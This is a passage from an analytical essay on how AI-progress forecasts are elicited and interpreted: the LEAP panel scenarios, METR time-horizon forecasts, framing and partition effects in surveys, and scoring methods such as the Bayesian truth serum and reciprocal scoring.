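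The two answers are easier to reconcile if the 20% means only that the rapid scenario would be the closest of the three descriptions. AI could fall well short of AGI and still be closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one. Predicted mistakes by the panel in 2030, or a long delay before a majority accepts that AGI has arrived, would widen the gap further. The AGI question also requires a system on sale, while the scenario question counts any system with the capability.

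In Wave 8, the institute ran a more direct test by asking when the rapid scenario itself will arrive, but it didn't report the answers in its announcement.

### The most popular forecast and the average probability

The institute based its question about AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 includes the rise of humans. As in the first wave, panelists gave a probability for each level rather than predicting how a panel would vote.

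On average, experts gave a 35% probability to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Together, that is an average probability of 70% that AI will matter at least as much as electricity.

The institute also reported that Level 8 was the modal forecast of 53% of the experts who had answered in both waves. The 53% and the 35% come from slightly different groups of experts, but that isn't why they differ. A single group can produce both figures, as the invented panel of 100 experts below shows.

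| | Level 7 or lower | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 experts | 25% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 30 experts | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 17 experts | 10% | 28% | 38% | 24% |
| Average of all 100 | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% |

Level 8 is the modal forecast of the 53 experts in the first row, but each of them thinks AI will more likely than not end up at another level. The other 47 give Level 8 nearly a one-in-three chance, and none of that probability counts towards the 53% modal share. If all 100 experts gave Level 8 a 35% chance and split the rest evenly between the other columns, the average would stay the same but the modal share would be 100%.

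The modal share can also be far too low. Suppose half a panel gives Level 7 50%, Level 8 45% and Level 9 5%, and the other half swaps the figures for Levels 7 and 9. Level 8 then has by far the highest average probability, at 45%, but its modal share is zero because nobody rates it most likely.

A level's modal share is the percentage of panelists who would choose it if asked to pick the one they thought most likely. If LEAP's experts had voted this way in May 2026, the correct prediction for Level 8 would have been about 53% of the vote. Reporting that figure as the experts' probability for Level 8 would have overstated their probability by 18 points.

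Modal forecasts can also exaggerate changes of opinion. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of matched experts whose modal forecast was Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, but their average expected level (each level multiplied by its probability, then added up) rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. An expert who moves one percentage point from Level 7 to Level 8 raises her expected level by 0.01, but if the two levels were almost tied, that could change her modal forecast from Level 7 to Level 8. A rise in the share of experts whose modal forecast is Level 8 also doesn't show which way people moved, since some may have come down from Level 9.

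Among superforecasters, both measures rose. Their most common modal forecast was Level 7 (38%) in 2025 and Level 8 (43%) in 2026. Their expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase. Most people's forecasts were fairly stable, however. Among the matched participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

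### Forecasts that a measurement will settle

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares AI agents with human professionals on the same tasks, mostly in software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's 80% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 80%. The 50% horizon, better known because of METR's charts, is longer.

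The institute asked for the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of 2026, and the year a model would reach eight hours.

| Median forecast | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of reaching eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The 80% is an AI agent's success rate, and the 50% is the forecaster's credence. The median expert gave a 50% chance that an agent would reach that success rate in 2030 or earlier, so 2030 is an unconditional median, unlike the 2050 in the AGI question.

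When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes below the experts' median.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models' capabilities in areas relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If the 80% horizon had doubled every four months after 8 May, it would have reached about 9.5 hours by 20 November. Even if it had doubled only every eight months, it would have reached about 5.4 hours, well above all three groups' medians for the end of 2026. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the spring of 2027, years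 before the experts' median date.

Readers can roughly estimate a model's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon, since METR says the two have followed very similar trends. On the day METR added Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the model's 50% horizon was presumably at least 16 hours, or about five times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

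No panel votes on these questions, but forecasters still have to predict some human decisions. METR doesn't measure every model. It had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, for example, and it warned on its page against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It also revises its methods. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, acknowledging a "slight change in the quantity being estimated", and in March it corrected a mistake in its calculations.

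The measurements depend heavily on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible systematic errors in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that large would put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon anywhere from 1.3 to 7 hours, a range that contains all three groups' forecasts for the end of the year. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

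Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolated the early trend to longer tasks was assuming that AI's underlying ability would improve faster than before.

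These uncertainties are still easier to handle than those of a panel vote. METR publishes a number and the method behind it, so the institute can score everyone's forecast even if the number is slightly wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had done somewhat better. Nobody could make that comparison for the probabilities on the Technological Richter Scale, because no organisation measures whether AI matters as much as electricity.

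METR also measures something much narrower than AGI or a scenario. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because the test tasks are cleaner than most real work and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### Scenarios as conditions

In the next two waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to assume a scenario for AI progress by 2030 and forecast what else would happen. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, from May and June 2026, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, from June and July.

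| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

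A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

A panelist can answer these questions without saying how likely rapid progress is. But anyone who wants an overall forecast has to put the probability back in, and with catastrophes it matters a lot. Suppose a forecaster shares the median figures for 2030 and thinks moderate progress is as safe as slow progress. With a 14% probability of rapid progress, her overall risk is

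0.14 × 1% + 0.86 × 0.08% = 0.21%.

With a 4% probability, it is 0.12%. The first figure is the economists' average probability that the rapid scenario wins the vote, and the second is a credence that could underlie it. Mistaking one for the other would nearly double the estimated risk.

The institute summarised the catastrophe results as a roughly fivefold increase in risk if progress is rapid rather than slow, from 2% to 10% by 2100 and from 1% to 5% by 2050. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. These are ratios of two medians, so they may not match the increase a typical expert expects. For AI's share of total catastrophic risk, the institute instead calculated each respondent's share and then took the median, which was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. The same procedure would have shown how much each expert thought rapid progress raised the risk.

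Even then, the answer would not necessarily be the effect of rapid progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of forecasters who expect a worse economy if the Democrats win an election. They may think that a bad economy under a Republican president would make a Democratic victory likely, not that the Democrats would damage the economy. Similarly, a forecaster might expect rapid AI progress mainly if governments leave AI companies alone, which could raise the risk of catastrophe at any speed of progress.

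The institute says only that the conditional questions "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, but it makes a stronger claim about life expectancy. It writes that rapid progress would increase American life expectancy by almost 16 years by 2100, which is the whole forecast rise from today's 79 to 95. Experts expected a rise of six years even with slow progress, so faster progress can account for at most ten.

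Panelists' written reasons suggest that they had causes in mind, at least for catastrophes. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. On disease, many doubted that treatments discovered by AI would greatly reduce deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the number of deaths high. Several thought AI could instead help by reducing poverty.

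## How the list of scenarios and the answer format change stated probabilities

Even when experts give their own probabilities instead of predicting how a panel will vote, their answers depend on the question's wording, the options listed, and whether they answer in percentages or odds. In two earlier surveys, changes of this kind moved a forecast date by 69 years and the estimated risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Bouchard cited both results in the LEAP dispute as reasons to distrust a scenario question that the institute had asked in only one form.

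### Tasks, occupations and dates

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% of those it reached replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2116 that they could do so for every occupation.

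If the questions are taken literally, the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to more sceptics getting the question about occupations.

But the two sets of questions differed in more than one word. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they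 thought about tasks, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be possible. The survey can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

The survey's task question was about machines that can do every task, but the 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as being about machines that can carry out "most human professions". This description makes the gap look less strange than it is, because machines that can do most professions would naturally come sooner than machines that can do all of them.

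Each question also came in two forms. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within three fixed periods. The table shows some of the median answers, as reported by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
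| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

The typical researcher put the chance of full automation within 20 years at 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. None of these questions mentioned a panel or a vote.

The published dates combine the two forms. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For tasks, that was 24 years away. It would have been 17 years away using only the answers from people who gave dates, and 34 years away using only the answers from people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate.

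An average can also describe a view that few people hold. Adamczewski found that the forecasts for occupations by 2080 and 2100 included one large group near 0% and another near 100%. He suggests combining the task and occupation forecasts and reporting two dates, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that other writers quoted the task result far more often than the occupation result, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

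Some changes of wording made little difference. AI Impacts asked in three ways about the risk of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The share of people who put the risk at 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. The 51% was for a question that named loss of control over AI as the cause. That outcome can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, which 47% of people put at 10% or more, but the four-point difference could easily be chance.

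These forecasts are now out of date. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they don't seem to have been published. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis three years after the survey.

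### Percentages and odds

The second result Bouchard cited comes from the Forecasting Research Institute itself. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on existential risks, in which the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%. It also asked 912 college graduates from the general public, whose median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

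The institute then gave the same group a list of ten events and their probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and this time asked them to answer by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

Bouchard's post doesn't mention that these respondents were members of the public. Karger said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that the institute had not yet tried the test on experts or superforecasters. Their answers may shift less, since many of them had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change experts' answers by a factor of 750.

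The test changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, but the examples clearly mattered. When the institute later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and used whichever listed number seemed to express that.

Asking for percentages can also distort answers by inflating estimates of remote risks. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has few numbers to choose from when expressing a remote risk, and may choose 5%.

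The lower figures may not be the more accurate ones. Karger suggests testing people on known risks to find out which format works best. During the interview, he asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, so it is weak evidence that giving an example improves accuracy.

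In scenario surveys, the risk that the answer format will distort the results is greatest when the probabilities are small. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, and nobody knows what the median would have been if experts had answered in odds. People use percentages like 23% or 50% every day, so there is less reason to expect the format to have a huge effect on those answers.

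But some people think rapid progress is itself a remote possibility. Bouchard first put its probability at less than 1 in 10,000. She later judged it less likely than being struck by lightning over five years, a chance she took to be about 1 in 250,000. Both answers are upper limits, so they are consistent, but the comparison with lightning led her to a limit 25 times lower. It might have had a similar effect on someone in the institute's survey.

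### The pull towards equal shares

A list of scenarios can influence the probabilities people give even if it contains no numbers. Someone who knows nothing about three options might reasonably give each a third. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people tend to start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they do know. The result is partition dependence, in which the probability people give an event changes with how the surveyor divides up the possibilities. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

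Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had found something similar in 1978, when they asked people why a car might fail to start. They showed some people a long list of causes and others a shorter one, each ending with "all other problems". People with the shorter list should have moved all the probability of the missing causes into that last category, but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

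The effect also appears when nothing is hidden, so people forgetting causes they can't see can't fully explain it. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Answers moved towards one-half when the wording compared Sunday with the rest of the week, and towards one-seventh when it drew attention to the seven days.

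To see what this could do to a scenario survey, suppose a forecaster's credences are 40% for slow, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid. Her stated probabilities are a mixture, with a weight of 70% on these credences and 30% on equal shares. With three scenarios, equal shares are 33.3% each, so her answer for rapid is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 17%.

Now the surveyor adds a fourth scenario, "stalled", in which AI hardly improves. The forecaster thinks 15 of the 40 percentage points she gave "slow" belong to it. Her beliefs about AI haven't changed, but an equal split now gives each scenario 25%, and two of the four scenarios describe little progress. She answers 18% for "stalled", 25% for "slow", 42.5% for "moderate" and 14.5% for "rapid". If the surveyor had instead divided "rapid" into "rapid" and "extreme", two of the four would have described fast progress.

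| | Her credence | Three scenarios | Four, with slow divided | Four, with rapid divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, including stalled | 40% | 38% | 43% | 35.5% |
| Moderate | 50% | 45% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Rapid, including extreme | 10% | 17% | 14.5% | 22% |

Merging scenarios has an effect too. If the only choices were "rapid" and "slower than rapid", she would answer 22% for rapid.

Some changes of this kind are justified. If the surveyor added a scenario between moderate and rapid, it would be the best match for some worlds that had previously counted as rapid, so rapid's probability should fall. But adding "stalled" would only reclassify worlds that had counted as slow, so the probabilities of stalled and slow should add up to slow's previous probability.

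The pull toward equal shares can also make fast progress look less likely. On the Technological Richter Scale, LEAP's respondents divided their probability among six levels, three of which put AI at least on a par with electricity. Equal shares would give those three a total of 50%. The experts' actual average was 70%. If equal shares had the same 30% weight here, the experts really believed 79%.

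### Was the slow scenario too advanced?

Bouchard, who had originally complained that LEAP's slow scenario assumed too much progress, later put that scenario's probability at well under 0.1%. She wrote that she would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI more or less stagnated. She worried that without a lower option, respondents would take the slow scenario as the least progress they should expect and raise their answers.

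Her most specific evidence concerned the scenario's household robots. In a comment under titotal's essay, she pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores in about 2035. Both forecasts are for more capable robots than the scenario's, which load dishwashers slowly and with occasional help, so they don't show that the scenario's robots will be late. She also cited experts who predicted in 2020 and 2021 that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years, which seems roughly in line with the scenario.

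Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute that year, disagreed with her. He argued that the question covered every possibility, because the slow scenario would still be the best match if AI fell short of it. He also thought most of the capabilities in that scenario were close to what AI could already do in 2025. If respondents had seen the scenario as a very high bar, they would have expected AI to fall short of it and chosen slow, but their average for slow was only 28%. He accepted that the survey could have offered another option for progress that fell behind all three scenarios.

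Murphy defended the survey mostly on practical grounds. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The institute had tested a version with a section on current capabilities. That section might have exposed some of the disagreement about how advanced the slow scenario was, but it would also have added to the burden on respondents. Murphy said the question was never meant to capture extreme outcomes, meaning anything above or below the three descriptions. Another commenter, Toby Crisford, suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement on the AI of 2025 and asking separately what current systems could do.

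The "best matching" wording resolves the logical objection but not the psychological one. Bouchard worried about what the list would suggest to people, and even a complete list can suggest that substantial progress is normal. As the example above shows, a second option at the low end could have raised the total for slow progress without changing anyone's mind about AI.

### The slow scenario and the AI of December 2026

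By December 2026, four years before the deadline, AI had reached or passed several of the capabilities in the slow scenario.

For software, the scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. METR reported in November 2026 that public models completed half of its new, harder tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, but the Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects from many fields. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat the human professional on 41.3% of those projects, up from 2.5% for the best system a year earlier. AI has probably met this standard or is close to it.

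For research, the scenario sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because its AI rarely solves difficult problems and people make almost all the breakthroughs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of several major AI results in mathematics and computer science that autumn, goes well beyond that maximum. Progress elsewhere is less even. Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from its own research in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task.

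In the scenario, AI can make a three-minute song that listeners would judge as good as a major label's. Deezer (October 2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, but that they made up only 1–3% of streams. Neither number measures how the songs would do in a blind test. The scenario's AI can also resolve most customer complaints. Revelio Labs (October 2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centres had 5.3% fewer jobs than at the 2023 peak, but that measures how companies use AI rather than what AI can do, which is what the scenario describes.

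Bouchard's doubts remain most plausible for household robots, and success in mathematics is little evidence of whether robots can handle dishwashers. The scenario's item on factory robots was hardly a forecast, because its example is handling wafers in chip factories, which machines were already doing long before 2025. The item on cars requires no achievement either, since it is only the claim that no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

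Bouchard's estimate of less than 0.1% now looks far too low for the parts of the slow-progress scenario that involve only software. Tereick was closer when he said that most of the scenario was near what AI could do in 2025. For someone answering today, slow progress by 2030 would mean little further improvement in software and a step backwards in mathematics. That is close to the stagnation option Bouchard wanted, so it partly meets her objection. But later progress can't show whether the list influenced the experts who answered in the summer of 2025, because they answered before it happened.

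### What one version of a question can show

Tereick took the 28% as a sign that respondents hadn't found the slow scenario wildly unreasonable as a floor. Bouchard replied that people could use this kind of argument to excuse any result, and compared it to running a drug trial without a control group. If 95% of the answers had gone to the slow scenario, someone could have said that respondents had seen through the framing.

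She is right that the 28% can't measure the effect of the list, because we don't know what the same people would have answered with a different list. But the result is still some evidence about what they believed. Respondents who shared her view of AI would have expected nearly everyone to choose slow, whether they were giving probabilities or predicting votes. An average of 28% is much easier to explain if most of them didn't share her view, because otherwise the list must have changed their answers a great deal.

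Answers to a single version of the question can also show the maximum strength of some biases. If people put a weight of w on equal shares among three scenarios, none of their answers can be lower than w/3. A quarter of LEAP's experts answered 10% or less for the rapid scenario, so their weight on equal shares was at most 30%, the figure in the example, whether they thought they were predicting votes or giving their own credences. The other three-quarters may have put more weight on equal shares.

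There is no similar limit for the bias Bouchard had in mind. If the slow scenario made modest progress seem inevitable, some people would have switched from slow to moderate, and their answers would look the same as those of people who had expected moderate progress all along.

Tereick suggested checking for the bias against questions that don't list scenarios, such as forecasts of employment or test scores. If a respondent expected little progress on those questions but gave the slow scenario a low share, that would be a sign that the list had an effect. He doubted there was any such mismatch, while Bouchard found the questions hard to compare, and neither presented a detailed comparison.

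A more reliable test would give half of a panel, chosen at random, a fourth scenario in which AI stalls. If the list has no effect, that half's average probability for stalled and slow combined should match the other half's average for slow. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, at least one list has distorted the answers, but the comparison wouldn't show which. AI Impacts has had the same difficulty with its forecast dates since 2016, when people who gave probabilities put full automation later than people who gave years.

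## Asking for a belief and a prediction about peers together

A prediction about peers is much more useful when the same survey also collects people's own beliefs. Researchers have developed several methods that combine the two, mostly for questions whose answers nobody can check. The 2025 LEAP question collected only the prediction.

### Rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system for multiple-choice questions. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each one. A respondent who chooses answer k receives the score

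ln(xₖ / gₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, yⱼ is the share she predicted, and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her own answer (with n people, the nth root of the product). The part before the plus sign is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if she predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise. In Prelec's general formula, the surveyor can give the second part more or less weight.

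Suppose a large panel votes in December 2030 on whether the rapid scenario is the best match. Its members are reluctant to call progress rapid. If the rapid scenario does fit best, 40% of them will get the impression that it does, and if it doesn't, 10% will. They all know these figures and start out thinking the two cases are equally likely.

Assume that progress is equally likely to have been rapid or not, and that 40% of a panel would think it was rapid if it was, compared with 10% if it wasn't. A member who thinks progress was rapid should be 80% confident of it, because that impression is four times as common when it is right as when it is wrong. A member with the opposite impression should still give rapid progress a 40% chance. If everyone votes according to their impression, the first member should expect 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of the panel to vote for rapid, and the second should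 expect 22%.

| | If rapid fits best | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for rapid | 40% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 26% | 23% |
| First part of the score for voting "rapid" | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| First part of the score for voting "not rapid" | −0.20 | 0.16 |

The member who is 80% confident of rapid progress expects to score 0.17 if she votes honestly and −0.12 if she doesn't. The member who gives it 40% expects to score 0.02 if he votes honestly and −0.33 if he doesn't. Both therefore expect a higher score from voting honestly, even though the surveyor never learns which scenario fits best. This is because each member takes their own impression as evidence that it is common, and so thinks the rest of the panel underestimates how many people share it.

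The guarantee holds only if the panel is large, the other members answer honestly, everyone starts from the same beliefs, and people who give the same answer draw the same conclusions from it. These are strong assumptions, but the surveyor doesn't need to know the 40% or the 10%, which a reader would need to decode a predicted vote share.

The answer options can also be ranges of probability. LEAP could ask experts whether the probability they give to rapid progress is between 0% and 10%, between 10% and 20%, and so on, and ask them to predict how many colleagues will choose each range. The institute could then award prizes within weeks. This would only partly answer LEAP's defence that a question needs something to score, because the prizes would reward honesty and the institute would still not learn who forecasts well.

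### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two pieces of information to work out which answer is right. They count the votes for each answer, average everyone's predictions of those votes, and select the answer that got more votes than people predicted.

The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. One example asks people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly vote yes, probably because they know it as a large historic city in that state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The minority who vote no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for yes is therefore higher than the actual vote for yes, so the rule picks no. When the question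 is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, yes wins by more than people predicted, so the rule keeps the majority's correct answer.

Asking people how confident they are wouldn't be enough to tell these cases apart. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a simplified model of the two questions, in which everyone reasons perfectly.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
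| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the votes and confidence levels could not tell the columns apart. This is a good reason to keep a question about peers in a scenario survey, since we can't tell from experts' credences alone whether a minority knows something the rest of the panel doesn't.

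Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, the diagnosis of skin lesions by dermatologists, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The gain over majority voting was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits and the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

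The results for art are the most relevant to a panel that is hesitant to call progress rapid. Few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so people who didn't recognise a work reasonably guessed that it sold for less. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority of a panel of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each person had used the same general fact about prices, so the majority vote counted that fact many times. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% voted for it.

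Choosing the surprisingly popular answer would also correct the reluctant panel of 2030. If rapid fits best, 40% vote for it, which is more than the panel's average prediction of 0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 22% = 27%. If rapid doesn't fit best, only 10% vote for it, which is less than the average prediction of 23%. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore right in both cases, even though the majority always votes against rapid. It would still be right if members reported the most likely vote share instead of the average, as people did in Bouchard's volcano example. Members who thought progress was rapid would then predict 40% and the others 10%, so the average prediction would be 22% if rapid fits best and 13% if it doesn't.

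The rule is less suited to forecasts. It finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and in 2026 nobody has evidence about surprises in 2029. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this limit explicit by asking which answer is more likely given current evidence. Someone who wants an answer to win can also manipulate the rule by predicting a dishonestly low vote for that answer. Prelec and colleagues propose using the truth serum's scoring to deter this.

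### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. The method is intended for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent, since nobody can observe the same country both with and without the policy.

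Forecasters might all agree on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the research, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do the research too to match it.

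In the paper's formal model, each forecaster gets an independent and unbiased reading of the truth and has no other information. Her reading is then her best guess about both the truth and the average of everyone else's forecasts, so her prediction about her peers reveals exactly what she believes.

A prize for matching the median answer stops encouraging honesty when people share some information but not all of it. If members of the reluctant panel were asked for their probability that rapid fits best, their honest answers would be 80% or 40%. Whichever case is true, most members have the impression that progress wasn't rapid, so the median honest answer is certain to be 40%. A member who believes 80% and wants the prize should therefore report 40%, and the survey would lose the minority view that the surprisingly popular rule is designed to find.

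Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and propose using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. They also discuss forecasters who expect their peers to be biased, and rely on choosing people with good records because there is less reason to expect bias from them. Other problems they discuss are forecasters who don't make an effort and friends on opposite teams who coordinate their answers.

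In a test of the incentive, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They were randomly assigned to three groups. In one, the most accurate forecasters won $100 prizes. In another, the prizes went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes went to people drawn by lot.

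| Basis for prizes | Median error of central forecasts | Median error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. Predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the outcome for central forecasts. It was slightly but significantly worse for the full range, which included estimates of unlikely high and low values.

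Predicting the superforecaster panel was easier than predicting one another. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy, so participants had good reason to expect the panel to be near the truth and couldn't have coordinated with it on a low-effort answer. Equal accuracy across groups also doesn't prove that each person reported her own belief.

The second study used the full method. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams hadn't communicated, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. However, both teams could have made the same errors. Their pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and 110,212 in 2021, when almost 317,000 died in the first nine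 months.

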